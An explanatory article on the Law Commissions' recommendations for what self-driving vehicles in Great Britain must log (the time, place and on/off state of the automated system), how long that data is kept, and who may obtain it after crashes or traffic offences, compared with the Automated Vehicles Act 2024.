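# The Law Commissions' recommendations on recording, keeping and sharing data from self-driving vehicles

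## Why does a self-driving vehicle need to keep a record?

A self-driving vehicle can drive itself for at least part of a journey without anyone controlling it or watching the road. Great Britain has been preparing a legal regime for such vehicles since 2018. Part of that regime covers what data the vehicle must log about its own driving, how long the data must be kept, and who may have it after a collision or a traffic offence. The proposals come from *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a joint report with 75 recommendations by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. These public bodies promote law reform, and together they are called the Law Commissions.

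A self-driving vehicle needs to keep a record because the person in the driving seat is responsible for the driving only when the automated driving system (ADS) is off. The ADS is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. After a crash, somebody has to establish whether it was on, and the person in the driving seat may be an unreliable witness.

### The review

The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a UK government unit, asked for the review in 2018. The Law Commissions' first consultation paper, published in November 2018, covered safety assurance and legal liability. The second, in October 2019, covered passenger services with no driver on board and received 109 written responses, according to the Law Commission's *Responses to consultation show future for self-driving passenger vehicles*. The third, in December 2020, covered the legislation itself. It contained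 58 questions and received 117 responses, by the Scottish Law Commission's count. The official summary of *Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives a total of 404 written responses and more than 350 meetings. The final report was published on 26 January 2022.

The Commissions often give support for a proposal as a percentage of the people and organisations who chose to reply, so the figures do not measure public opinion. Many respondents had a stake in the outcome, including insurers, vehicle makers and lawyers who act for injured people. The numbers are also small, because few respondents answered every question. For example, 66% (38 of the 58 who answered) agreed that the existing rules on causation and shared fault were adequate for now.

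### Who answers for the driving

Many cars already steer, brake and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must still watch the road and remains fully responsible. The Law Commissions wanted a clear legal distinction between this kind of assistance and self-driving. They relied on research showing that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to perform it. Once people have stopped paying attention to the road, they can do little to avoid an imminent collision. The Commissions reasoned that it would be unfair to hold people responsible for missing a hazard after telling them they could look away. A new authorisation authority would therefore decide which vehicles and features legally count as self-driving.

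When a vehicle is driving itself, the person in a position to operate the controls becomes a "user-in-charge". Under the recommendations, this person has immunity from offences that arise from the driving, such as speeding, running a red light and dangerous driving. The user-in-charge still has other duties, such as arranging insurance, checking the load and making sure that children wear seatbelts.

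Responsibility for the driving passes to the Authorised Self-Driving Entity (ASDE), the company that puts the vehicle forward for authorisation. The consultation papers called it the ADSE. It may be the manufacturer, a software designer or a joint venture between them. If the vehicle runs a red light while driving itself, the in-use regulator, which monitors authorised vehicles on the road, takes the matter up with the ASDE. The regulator's main aim is to find out what happened and improve safety, but it could also impose sanctions, including civil penalties and suspension of the authorisation.

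Some vehicles will need nobody at the controls. Everyone on board would be a passenger, and a licensed no-user-in-charge (NUIC) operator would oversee the journey. The operator would not be criminally liable for the driving either.

In a vehicle with a user-in-charge, driving can pass between the automated driving system and the user-in-charge several times in one trip. A motorway feature might drive for an hour and then issue a transition demand, a request that the user-in-charge take over within a set time. The Commissions noted reviews suggesting that ten seconds may be enough time to take over, though they found no clear evidence for this. If a speed camera catches the car speeding at around the time of the handover, the police need to know whether the automated driving system was still driving.

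### Who pays after a crash

Civil claims also depend on whether the vehicle was driving itself. In a collision between conventional vehicles, the person whose negligence caused it, usually a driver, is liable. The injured party claims against that driver, whose insurer pays. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which predates the final report, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident "when driving itself", the insurer is directly liable to anyone who suffers damage as a result. The victim does not have to prove that a person was at fault.

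Once the insurer has settled with the victim, it can try to get its money back by bringing a secondary claim against anyone else liable for the accident, such as another driver, or the manufacturer if the vehicle or its ADS was defective. Public bodies that own vehicles and do not buy insurance take on the insurer's role and pay the victim themselves.

The scheme covers death, personal injury and most property damage, but not damage to the automated vehicle. A victim who was partly to blame receives less. Someone in charge of the vehicle gets nothing from the insurer if the only cause of the accident was their negligence in letting the vehicle drive itself at an unsuitable time. A policy may exclude claims by an insured person who failed to install updates that they knew, or ought to have known, were safety-critical.

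The meaning of "caused" is less settled. For example, an automated vehicle might stop without warning and the car behind it stop safely, only for a third car to hit the second. Respondents disagreed about how far the Act requires some fault before the automated vehicle can be said to have caused such a collision. Most insurers wanted guidance so that they could price the risk, while many lawyers preferred to leave the point to the courts. The Commissions judged the Act "good enough for now" and urged the government to act quickly if disputes began to delay claims. They did ask for one gap to be closed before the first authorisations. The Act gives no claim where the vehicle is uninsured, and the existing safety net for victims of uninsured drivers requires a driver to claim against.

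### The same crash with the system on and off

A simple case shows how much depends on whether the ADS was on. A car on a motorway runs into the back of a van. The van driver breaks a wrist, and the woman in the car's driving seat injures her neck. Her car has insurance and up-to-date software, and the van driver did nothing wrong. The example assumes that if the ADS was off, she was careless, and that if it was on, she had engaged it properly and it made the mistake.

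| | ADS off | ADS on |
|---|---|---|
| The van driver's injury | He claims against her as the negligent driver, and her insurer covers her liability | Her insurer is directly liable to him, and he need not prove fault |
| Her own injury | Compulsory motor insurance does not cover it | Her insurer pays |
| Recovery by the insurer | Nobody else is at fault, so the cost stays with the insurer | The insurer may claim against the manufacturer or another party liable for the fault |
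| Consequences for the driving | She may face prosecution | She has immunity under the recommendations, and the regulator deals with the ASDE |

Whether the ADS was on makes little practical difference to the van driver, because the same insurer pays him either way. The 2018 Act requires a single policy to cover both kinds of driving so that victims do not get caught in a dispute about who or what was in control. The woman has much more at stake, because if the ADS was on, she can claim for her injury and need not fear prosecution. She therefore has every reason to say that it was on. The insurer has mixed interests, because it would have to pay two people instead of one but could try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The manufacturer would rather the system had been off. Nobody in this dispute is a neutral witness, and the company behind the ADS is likely to hold the data.

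Timing can matter as much as whether the ADS was on. If the woman had taken back control two seconds before the impact, the parties would need to know when the car issued its transition demand and when the ADS disengaged, and people don't remember such short intervals very reliably.

### Why human evidence is not enough

Insurers today rely heavily on what the insured driver tells them, but the Law Commissions expected this to change with self-driving vehicles. A user-in-charge may not have been looking at the road, or may be the victim making the claim. Even an honest and observant user-in-charge has less incentive to help the insurer, because neither their conduct nor their no-claims bonus is likely to be in question. A vehicle with no user-in-charge (NUIC) may have been carrying only passengers, or travelling empty.

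Insurers have to rely on the vehicle's own data to check whether it was at the alleged place, whether it was driving itself, and whether the alleged damage occurred. The Forum of Insurance Lawyers told the Commissions that without such data, claims would be "very difficult if not impossible to defend".

The hardest cases are those in which the vehicle registers no collision. No international standard for collision detection existed when the Commissions reported, and they warned that systems then on the market might miss many low-energy impacts, including those with pedestrians and cyclists. If a cyclist says a self-driving car clipped her at a junction and drove on, but the car logged no impact, the missing entry proves little. A log of where the car was and whether the ADS was on could not show whether the car touched her, but it would at least allow the insurer to reject an invented claim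 or take a genuine one seriously.

### The two recorders

Automated vehicles generate huge amounts of data, but the international rules in place in 2022 required them to record very little of it. Those rules provided for two recorders with different functions.

An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. The EU required one in both conventional and automated vehicles from July 2022 to help analysts study patterns of collisions. The Law Commissions explained that such a device cannot settle an individual claim. With the technology of the time, it would not record a collision with something much lighter than the vehicle, such as a pedestrian or a motorcycle. As then conceived, it would also not record details of the individual vehicle, so an investigator could not use it to look into a particular incident. Nor could an investigator tell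 from speed and braking data alone whether a person or the ADS was driving.

The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) comes closer to what a claim requires. This on-board log was first required by UN Regulation 157, which entered into force in January 2021 and sets international technical rules for automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer a car and control its speed in lane on motorway-type roads. The DSSAD must make a dated and timed entry whenever the system switches on or off or issues a transition demand, and whenever the vehicle detects a collision. In the motorway example, the log would show whether the ADS was on when the car struck the van.

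The log has two weaknesses as evidence. The regulation did not specify which collisions a vehicle must be able to detect, so the log depends on sensors that may not detect a collision with a pedestrian. It also did not require the log to include location, although this was technically feasible. An entry showing that the ADS was on at 14:32 is of limited help to an insurer who needs to know whether the car was at the junction then.

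The Commissions looked for the minimum that would make their own scheme work, rather than trying to design a complete system of crash data, and concluded that the log needed to record location as well as time. They also recommended that the data be kept for 39 months, and that those who control it have a duty to disclose it to insurers who need it to decide claims fairly. Most questions of data protection and privacy were outside their terms of reference. They addressed access to data only where another part of the scheme depended on it, and acknowledged that much work remained on standards for collision data and on preserving privacy.

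### From recommendations to regulations

Parliament has since passed the main legislation, but much of the detail still depends on regulations.

- August 2022: the UK government accepted the case for a new regime and set out its plans in a policy paper, *Connected and automated mobility 2025*.
- 8 November 2023: the government introduced the Automated Vehicles Bill in the House of Lords, as the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) records.
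- 20 May 2024: the Bill received Royal Assent and became the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) describes the Act as building on the Law Commissions' review.
- 4 December 2025 to 5 March 2026: the government gathered views on the detailed rules through the Department for Transport's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework* (2025). Data collection, insurance and incident investigation were among the topics. In an accompanying statement to Parliament, the UK government adopted the Commissions' basic reasoning: insurers will need timestamped data showing whether the system was active in order to determine liability.
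- 15 May 2026: regulations on permits for automated passenger services came into force. Applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).
- 17 June to 9 September 2026: the government consulted on draft safety principles, the standard for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. It plans to lay the final version before Parliament in 2027, as announced by Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*.
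- 7 July 2026: the government laid regulations restricting the use of words such as "self-driving" in marketing. They take effect on 7 January 2027.

None of the 2026 measures specifies what a vehicle must record. The Commissions wanted the recording requirement to be part of authorisation, and in June 2026 the UK government said it would consult on the details of authorisation "in due course". It had not responded to the call for evidence by 28 July, when Simmons & Simmons reviewed progress. Business Car reported that the government planned to consult again in the second half of 2026 and to have regulations in place from the second half of 2027.

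Companies were testing vehicles on London's roads and hoped to carry passengers before the end of 2026. As of October, no fully autonomous passenger service had launched anywhere in Europe, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

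## What must the vehicle record, and for how long?

The Law Commissions' list of what a self-driving vehicle must record is short. In Recommendation 73, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission ask the authorisation authority to require the date, time and location of each occasion when:

- a self-driving feature switches on or off
- the vehicle issues a transition demand
- the vehicle detects a collision.

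The ASDE would have to keep each entry for 39 months after recording it. If an insurer requested the data within that time, the ASDE would have to keep it until the insurer received it. The list is a minimum, and the authority could ask for more.

Most of this was already in UN Regulation 157. As the Law Commissions noted in their 2020 consultation paper, the regulation also requires the DSSAD to record the reason for each entry, such as a system failure, and the software version in use. The Commissions added location, which had been discussed for the regulation but left out because of privacy concerns.

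Under Recommendation 10(3), the authority can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it is satisfied that the vehicle can record its location when the ADS is turned on or off and when it detects a collision. Recommendation 73 also mentions transition demands, but Recommendation 10(3) does not. The difference probably matters little, because the same authority would apply both.

### Why a time stamp is not enough

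A time stamp can show who was driving only if the time of the collision is known. If the vehicle detects the impact, the log records the time. Otherwise the time has to come from witnesses, who are usually much better at saying where a collision happened than exactly when.

The Law Commissions illustrated this with a car that clips a motorcyclist on a motorway, seriously injures him and drives on. The police know where the collision happened, but their only reliable time is that of the first emergency call, which passers-by may have taken a few minutes to make. Suppose the collision happened between 14:28 and 14:33, and the log shows that the ADS came on at 14:31. The police cannot tell from the log whether a person hit the motorcyclist and may face prison, or the ADS did and the regulator needs to investigate the ASDE.

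The Commissions also worried that a dishonest driver could hit someone, immediately switch on the ADS and then blame it. Recording the vehicle's location when the ADS is switched on would expose this, because the log would show that it happened at the scene. Without location data, both the driver and the ASDE could escape penalty. A court can convict the driver only if it is proved beyond reasonable doubt that a person was driving, and a regulator can penalise the ASDE only if the ADS was probably on.

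Insurers face a similar problem. In the Commissions' second example, six people claim for whiplash after a long delay, saying that a self-driving car stopped for no reason and caused a shunt behind it. The car's owner cannot remember ever being there. The claimants are unlikely to know the exact time, so the insurer needs to check whether the car was ever at that place.

In the analysis of responses to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), 67 of the 85 who answered (79%) agreed that vehicles should record location, two disagreed and 16 gave other answers. Many insurers considered location crucial, and one respondent from the industry thought automated vehicles would be uninsurable without it. Five AI, a developer, agreed that location could be useful but did not want it to be part of the test for whether a vehicle is self-driving.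 Recommendation 10 partly addresses this concern by listing the ability to record location separately from the ability to drive safely.

The two opponents were the Motorcycle Action Group, which objected on privacy grounds, and Oxbotica, another developer, which also had technical objections. It pointed out that GPS is unreliable when a vehicle starts up and does not work in underground car parks or among tall buildings. Some automated vehicles do not use GPS. Recommendation 73 uses only the word "location", which allows other methods, but the Commissions' explanation refers to GPS co-ordinates.

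Direct Line Group, an insurer, identified a more serious weakness. Records of where the ADS went on and off do not show where the vehicle went in between, so the insurer wanted the vehicle to record its location for as long as the ADS was on. If a car's ADS comes on near Reading at 09:00 and goes off near Bristol at 10:15, an insurer can estimate when the car passed a particular motorway junction, but two entries 75 minutes apart in a city could fit many different routes.

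The problem is worse for vehicles with no user-in-charge, which might drive themselves all day and record only a handful of entries. The Law Commissions thought in 2020 that the operators of these vehicles would always need to know where they were, and that standards should require operators to keep some of this location data, but they had not worked out the details. The minimum list is therefore much better suited to a car that hands over to a person fairly often than to a driverless taxi.

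### From early notice to long storage

In 2018 the Commissions thought automated vehicles might produce too much data to store for the whole limitation period. They first asked whether an injured person should have to notify the police or the insurer within a shorter fixed period, so that somebody could save the data.

The Law Commissions reported in 2019 that insurers supported this. Insurers expected vehicles to report most collisions automatically but were concerned about the rest. In a joint response, the Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research thought early notice would also deter claims without merit. Respondents suggested deadlines from 12 hours to six months.

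Claimant groups and many lawyers objected that this would treat victims differently according to the type of vehicle that hit them. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) argued that some victims would lack the capacity to report the incident, while others might think an injury was minor and later find that it was life-changing. The Magistrates Association added that victims might not realise the vehicle had an ADS. As a compromise, Five AI suggested encouraging victims to report promptly but still allowing them to claim if they did not, with the court taking the missing data into account.

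By 2020 the Law Commissions had accepted that the difficulty of storing data did not justify restricting victims' rights, and that companies would have to store it for longer instead. A footnote to UN Regulation 157 suggests that the on-board log needs room for 2,500 entries, which is about six months of use according to a Japanese study. Once the log is full, new entries may overwrite the oldest. But the regulation lets national law govern access to the data, so the UK could require companies to copy entries to a server and keep them there.

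The Commissions proposed keeping the data for three years, the normal limitation period. They preferred to start with a long period because deleted data cannot be recovered. Of the 73 respondents who answered, 36 agreed. The rest wanted either a longer or a shorter period.

APIL pointed out that claims often arrive on or just before the last day of the limitation period, so a three-year rule would allow the ASDE to delete the data on the day somebody needed it. In the final report, the Law Commissions accepted this and added three months for the insurer to request the data and the ASDE to find it. They considered four months but decided this was unnecessary, because a separate duty to share data with insurers would prevent the ASDE from deleting anything already requested.

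### Two late claims

If an undetected collision on 1 March 2028 injures an adult and a child who turns eight that day, the ASDE may delete the relevant entries on 1 June 2031 unless an insurer has asked for them.

| Claimant | Last day to claim | Position of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1 March 2031 | Available for three more months |
| Child in England or Wales | 1 March 2041, at age 21 | Deleted nine years and nine months earlier |
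| Child in Scotland | 1 March 2039, at age 19 | Deleted seven years and nine months earlier |

The adult's claim works as the Commissions intended, provided the insurer hears about it promptly. If the claim takes most of the three-month margin to reach the insurer, little time remains to ask for the data. The margin also depends on the limitation period starting on the day of the crash. It can start later if the injured person did not know at first that they might have a claim, and the 39 months would not be extended to match.

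The three extra months make almost no difference for the child. The data would last for the whole limitation period only if, at the time of the crash, the child was at least 17 years and nine months old in England or Wales, or 15 years and nine months old in Scotland. A younger child could still claim after the ASDE had deleted the data, but the claim would be harder for the child to prove and for the insurer to disprove.

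The Law Commissions answered that in most such cases somebody would have told the insurer about the accident within three years, even if nobody had started a court case. That seems reasonable for a serious injury, since a parent is likely to contact the insurer soon afterwards. A three-year period offers less protection to a child whose family does not act, or whose injury turns out to be serious only years later.

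### The case for a longer or shorter period

Supporters of a longer period were concerned about several kinds of late claim. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research mentioned injuries, such as whiplash, that can get worse over years. Paul Erdunast, a barrister, suggested four years to allow for the insurer's own claim against the manufacturer, which it can bring up to two years after settling with the victim. Other proposals included six years, eight years and, from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, 21 years to cover young children. One consultancy wanted no limit for the time being.

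Erdunast's concern is easier to meet than the problem of child claimants. An insurer that asks for the data while handling the victim's claim will already have it when it claims against the manufacturer. A child whose claim nobody has mentioned doesn't have this protection, because the insurer has had no reason to ask for the data.

Those who wanted a shorter period usually suggested six months. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT) called three years "disproportionate" and said it knew of no other country with such a requirement. It warned of "huge additional costs" for systems that would need longer storage only in the UK. The SMMT also suggested that the government consider changing the limitation period to fit the data rules. KPMG thought a shorter limitation period would have to cover all driving incidents, because claimants could not be expected to know whether a vehicle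 could drive itself. Others, including the Faculty of Advocates, objected to long storage on privacy grounds.

Several respondents cited Germany's six-month rule, but the Law Commissions had explained in the 2020 paper that German law makes an exception for accidents that kill or injure someone, when the data must be kept for three years. The disagreement is therefore about vehicles that nobody yet knows were involved in an accident, and these were the Commissions' main concern.

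The Law Commissions replied to the cost argument by pointing out how little data their list requires. The record is a simple text file with about 5,000 entries a year. Over 39 months, each vehicle would record about 16,250 entries, 6.5 times the number in the UN footnote. If each entry were 100 characters long, the whole file would be about 1.6 megabytes, roughly the size of one photograph.

Some objections assumed far more data. Five AI gave the example of one megabyte per minute of driving, which it estimated would come to about one terabyte over three years, some 600,000 times as much as the text file. It thought even that much storage would be sustainable, so the size of the file is a weak argument against 39 months. Companies would still have to run and secure a server for years, and the SMMT's objection to doing this only for the UK is a stronger argument. The Commissions said the period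 could be shortened if experience showed that long storage was almost never useful and cost too much.

### Is the minimum enough?

The list includes only collisions the vehicle detects, and hitting a person may barely slow a car. Under the draft UN rules the Law Commissions described in 2020, an event data recorder would generally trigger only if the vehicle lost at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A 1,500 kg car that hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and carries them forward loses only about 2.4 km/h from the impact. The Commissions expected the first automated lane keeping systems to detect collisions in a similar way.

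A United Nations telecommunications group working on AI for driving raised this gap with the Commissions. It had also asked members of the public about a hypothetical crash in which an empty self-driving vehicle hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road alone, with no witnesses. The Law Commissions reported that 99% said it was crucial to record data about the event. This shows how strongly people expect a record to exist, but the Commissions did not say how many people took part, and respondents did not have to weigh the cost or the loss of privacy.

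The data required under Recommendation 73 would not explain why a self-driving vehicle hit someone. If the vehicle failed to detect the impact, its log might show only that the automated driving system turned on at a depot in the morning and turned off there in the evening. If it did detect the impact, the log would also show the time and place.

In a 2021 review for the British Standards Institution, Reed, Khastgir and colleagues proposed that vehicles record more of the system's own processing, which they called "digital commentary driving". After a crash, investigators could find out what the ADS had detected, how it had classified each object and how it had predicted the object would move. In Molly's case, they could tell whether the system had failed to detect her, misclassified her or wrongly predicted that she would stop, each of which would need a different repair.

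Investigators also need to know what happened before the impact. The 2020 paper cited an American study which found that investigators would need 20 seconds of data from before the crash to understand 90% of accidents. US recorders held only five seconds. The insurer Allianz estimated that data from recorders built to the US standard could resolve only 42% of accidents involving injury. In some cases, Allianz needed camera footage from all round the vehicle.

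The Commissions did not decide which of this data companies should have to keep. In the final report, they acknowledged that the data then required would probably be inadequate for understanding what had gone wrong. Their list is a reasonable minimum for deciding whether a person or the ADS was driving, but it was unlikely to be enough for learning from a crash.

### The later UN rules

International rules have since moved closer to the Commissions' position on location and gone further on crash data. In its 2025 call for evidence, the Department for Transport described new UN guidance on the DSSAD. The guidance was to be the basis for the data storage requirements in a wider UN regulation on automated driving. The draft regulation at the time required a location for every time stamp.

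The guidance separates routine entries from fuller data about safety-critical events. The Department expected the routine entries to cover:

- when the vehicle starts and stops driving itself
- when a person brakes, accelerates or steers while it is doing so
- when it begins and ends an emergency manoeuvre
- when it detects a collision.

The entries for emergency manoeuvres could help with the whiplash claim, because the car would record an emergency stop even if it hit nothing. The Department's list does not include transition demands, but the Department does not present it as complete.

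After a safety-critical event such as a collision, the vehicle would also have to store sensor data, its own movements and the acceleration, braking and steering that the ADS had requested. This partly meets what Reed and colleagues wanted. It might not help Molly, because a vehicle that fails to detect a collision may not save this extra data either.

The UN guidance did not say how long companies must keep any of this data. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows ministers to require data collection through the rules on authorisation, and the Department for Transport said the government was considering requiring companies to keep data for 39 months. The department acknowledged the costs of storage, security and energy use, and expected to limit any requirement to the data needed to investigate insurance claims fairly and accurately. It left the details for a later consultation, including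 how much of the fuller crash data, if any, companies would have to keep for the whole 39 months.

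## Who can obtain the data, and what must the ASDE hand over?

The ASDE will usually hold the data, including data that might show its own system caused a crash. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted to make disclosure a condition of authorisation. Under Recommendation 13, an ASDE would have to disclose information whenever the law or the authorisation process required it. It would also have to cooperate with the authorisation authority, the in-use regulator and collision investigators. If it refused, the regulator could impose penalties or, in an extreme case, recommend that the authority withdraw authorisation.

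The Commissions' explanation sets out what each recipient should get:

- **Insurers and users:** the vehicle data needed to decide civil claims fairly.
- **Regulators:** reports of incidents, samples of performance data and evidence for investigations.
- **Collision investigators:** the ASDE's cooperation.
- **Local transport authorities, the police and emergency services:** information needed to improve traffic flow, respond to emergencies or deal with breaches of road rules.

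### Insurers

Recommendation 74 would require anyone who controls the data to disclose it to insurers where necessary to decide claims "fairly and accurately". The duty could apply to a NUIC operator as well as an ASDE. One reason for making it statutory was to give these companies a simple basis in data protection law for sharing personal data.

The other reason was competition. People had told the Law Commissions they feared that an ASDE would nominate its own insurer and refuse to release data to any other. Other insurers might then charge more or refuse to cover the vehicle, leaving owners with the ASDE's chosen insurer and probably higher premiums. This was a prediction, since Great Britain had not yet authorised any self-driving vehicles, but an ASDE would have a clear incentive to act this way.

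The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission reported that 63 of the 80 respondents who answered (79%) agreed with the proposal, five disagreed and 12 gave other answers. But insurers and manufacturers disagreed about what the duty should involve.

Insurers wanted deadlines for disclosure and sanctions for missing them. NFU Mutual pointed out that court rules set strict time limits for investigating liability after a road accident, and that an insurer can face extra costs if it misses them. Without a right to prompt disclosure, an insurer might have to accept or deny liability before seeing the data. Direct Line Group wanted regulators to enforce access, because going to court for each set of data would cause delays and raise premiums. The International Underwriting Association, which represents insurers in London, asked for data in a usable format and suggested that companies might also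 supply written reports on particular events.

Manufacturers feared that insurers would use the disclosure duty to look for evidence to support product liability claims against them. The SMMT strongly opposed the word "necessary", which it thought would give insurers "carte blanche". It preferred the French approach, which limits disclosure to the data strictly necessary to show whether the vehicle was driving itself, or the conditions in which a person took back control. The law firm Burges Salmon read "necessary" more narrowly, saying that the data must be more than useful and that disclosure must be a targeted and proportionate way of achieving a specific purpose.

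The wording matters in the earlier example of the car that runs into a van. If the log shows that the ADS was on and the van driver did nothing wrong, the insurer has enough information to pay him. Sensor data might also show that the software failed to recognise the van, which would help the insurer recover the money from the manufacturer. Recommendation 74 does not say whether "claims" includes the insurer's claim against the manufacturer. But a strict French-style list could prevent a fair decision even on the van driver's claim. If he had cut in sharply, the insurer might need camera footage to decide whether he was partly to blame.

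The SMMT and the carmakers Stellantis and Renault also argued that companies should share data only with the consent of the vehicle's owner or registered keeper. The Commissions feared that owners would refuse if the data showed that they had been driving and were at fault. This is a strong objection, because a consent rule would let owners withhold evidence against themselves.

The Law Commissions kept the general duty and left the details for later. They hoped that insurers and manufacturers would agree on what data to share and when, possibly through a neutral server. Four respondents had suggested a central database run by a neutral third party. One of them, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of uninsured drivers, wanted the government to consider this urgently, before automated vehicles came onto UK roads.

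If the two industries could not agree, the in-use regulator would issue a code of practice under Recommendation 75. Anyone disclosing data would have to "have regard" to the code, which is weaker than having to follow it, so insurers did not get the fixed deadlines they wanted. They would get sanctions only indirectly, because an ASDE that broke its legal duty to disclose would also breach a condition of its authorisation, and the regulator could act on that breach. An insurer that feared an ASDE was about to delete disputed data could ask a court for an injunction, but Direct Line wanted to avoid this kind of litigation.

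### Victims

Recommendation 74 gives victims no right to the data. APIL and the Forum of Complex Injury Solicitors told the Commissions that victims, their families and their lawyers would need access. The list of ASDE duties mentions "users", which would presumably include the person in the self-driving car's driving seat, but not the driver of another vehicle or a passing cyclist.

This matters little if the insurer accepts the claim. If the insurer disputes it, the victim has to argue without evidence that the insurer has seen. To avoid having to prove a driver's negligence, the victim must show that the ADS was on, which APIL warned would be "extremely challenging to prove" without the data. APIL was talking about data that an ASDE had already deleted, but a victim who cannot see the data has much the same problem. The victim would have to persuade the insurer to share it or ask a court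 to order disclosure.

The recommendation also does not mention public bodies that pay claims themselves, which would need the data for the same reasons as an insurer.

### From the speed camera to the ASDE

The Law Commissions used a speeding case to explain how data would reach the police and the regulator:

1. A camera detects a car travelling at 37 mph in a 30 mph area.
2. The police send the registered keeper a notice of intended prosecution, as they would for any other car.
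3. The keeper replies that the car was driving itself and provides data showing that the ADS was on.
4. If the software appears to be at fault, the police refer the case to the in-use regulator.
5. The regulator asks the ASDE how and why it happened, then decides on an appropriate sanction.

The ASDE could challenge both the finding and the sanction. It would not automatically be fined £130, as a human driver might be. The Commissions suspected that most infractions would come from missed signs or out-of-date maps. The regulator would need more than the log to find out why the car did not slow down.

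A keeper accused of speeding might not have a clear right to the data, because the list of ASDE duties includes access for users only in connection with civil claims. But the police could ask the ASDE directly, since its duties would include sharing information needed to deal with breaches of road rules.

The Commissions did not expect ASDEs to report many infractions. A car that misses a new speed limit will carry on as though it is driving legally, and the ASDE may not know about the change either. The police and local authorities would have to report most cases. A cyclist cut off by a self-driving car could complain to the regulator and perhaps upload camera footage, but would probably need the police to find out whether the car had been driving itself.

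Of the 71 respondents who answered, 53 (75%) agreed that the regulator should investigate all traffic infractions, including those that did not threaten safety, and three disagreed. The Institute of Highway Engineers agreed only if the regulator would act on reports from other agencies, because investigating everything itself would be "an impossibly large task". The Commissions accepted this and recommended that the regulator agree a procedure with the police and local authorities.

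### Comparing automated and human driving

The in-use regulator would also need data from vehicles even when nothing had gone wrong. Recommendation 19 would require it to measure the safety of automated driving against a standard set by the government, and to publish its findings. Recommendation 20 would let it collect data from ASDEs and NUIC operators to compare automated vehicles with conventional ones. Recommendation 57 would require NUIC operators to answer its requests for information about safety and about whether they still complied with the rules.

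These powers would provide data on self-driving vehicles, but not on the human drivers they would be compared with. The Law Commissions noted that road safety statistics are reliable for rare events such as deaths, but less so for common ones such as minor collisions. A small fleet of self-driving vehicles might have too few fatal crashes for a useful comparison, so the regulator would have to rely more on the less reliable figures for minor collisions.

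The Commissions wanted the regulator to explore "leading" measures, which indicate danger before anyone is hurt, alongside "lagging" measures of actual harm. Traffic infractions are one leading measure. A single car speeding at 37 mph may have harmed nobody, but a hundred similar cases could show that a company is slow to update its maps.

### When a company will not cooperate

The police can apply for a warrant to search a vehicle and download its data if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed an offence. Once it is clear that the ADS was driving, the person in the driving seat is cleared and there is no driving offence to investigate, so the police can no longer use this power to search for the cause of the incident.

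Recommendation 29 would fill this gap by allowing the in-use regulator to apply for a warrant. The Law Commissions had in mind cases where an ASDE has refused a request for information, or where a request would probably lead somebody to destroy, remove or tamper with the information. They hoped that companies would normally cooperate.

Recommendation 65 would create criminal offences for withholding safety information from a regulator or providing false or misleading information. They would apply when an ASDE sought authorisation, when a NUIC operator sought a licence, and when either responded to a regulator's later request. A company would have a defence if it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

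A senior manager would also commit an offence if they consented to the company's wrongdoing or connived in it. The person who signed the safety case or the response to a regulator would be liable too, unless they had taken proper care. The offence would be more serious if the company had misrepresented or concealed information about an increased risk of a particular type of incident, and an incident of that type then killed or seriously injured someone.

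A company could be prosecuted for these offences if it hid a known braking fault from the regulator, but not if it refused to give an insurer the log.

### Investigating without blame

Recommendation 32 would make an independent unit responsible for investigating serious, complex and high-profile collisions involving automated vehicles, without trying to decide who should pay or be punished. The unit would be similar to the existing bodies for air, rail and marine accidents. Of the 82 respondents who answered, 67 (82%) agreed and four disagreed. The developer Oxbotica thought such a unit could detect patterns across several companies' vehicles, such as crashes caused partly by an odd road design.

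The UK government was already consulting on a branch to investigate road collisions of all kinds. The Commissions thought that this branch, if created, should cover automated vehicles too, because early crashes would probably also involve conventional vehicles.

### What the 2024 Act provides

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives regulators most of the powers the Commissions wanted, but it does not directly require companies to share data with insurers. The table compares the recommendations with the Department for Transport's description of the Act.

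| Purpose | Law Commissions | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding insurance claims | A direct duty to disclose data (74) | Authorisation and licensing rules may require companies to share data, including with private businesses (section 14) |
| Investigating companies | Duties on ASDEs (13) and NUIC operators (57) | Notices requiring information or an interview (sections 16 to 18) |
| Punishing dishonesty | Offences by companies and individuals (65) | Offences by companies and individuals (sections 20 and 24 to 27) |
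| Searching for evidence | Search warrants (29) | Warrants to search company premises and seize items (sections 28 to 31) |
| Monitoring safety | A duty to collect and publish data (19), with powers to obtain it (20) | A duty to monitor safety (section 38) and procedures for investigating incidents (section 39) |
| Learning from crashes | An independent unit (32) | Independent inspectors with their own powers (sections 60 to 65) |

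In the speeding case, section 40 lets the government require the police and highway or traffic authorities to pass on what they know. The regulator could then send the ASDE an information notice. Ignoring the notice, answering it falsely or destroying evidence to avoid answering would be a criminal offence.

The Department for Transport expects to rely more on companies' own reports than the Commissions did. It expects ASDEs and NUIC operators to report their vehicles' traffic infractions regularly, and operators to notify the regulator of incidents. A user-in-charge would report incidents to the police. Draft UN rules would also require manufacturers to send initial, short-term and periodic reports to the authority that approved the vehicle. But the Department asked how a company might work out that its vehicle had committed an infraction, so it had not yet solved the problem of the missed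 speed limit.

Legal powers may not be enough to obtain the data. For example, a warrant to search an office in Britain may achieve little if the files are encrypted or on a server abroad. The Department asked for evidence about the difficulties caused by encryption and proprietary software, and about data stored on company servers or with cloud providers. It also asked how inspectors could obtain evidence held outside the UK.

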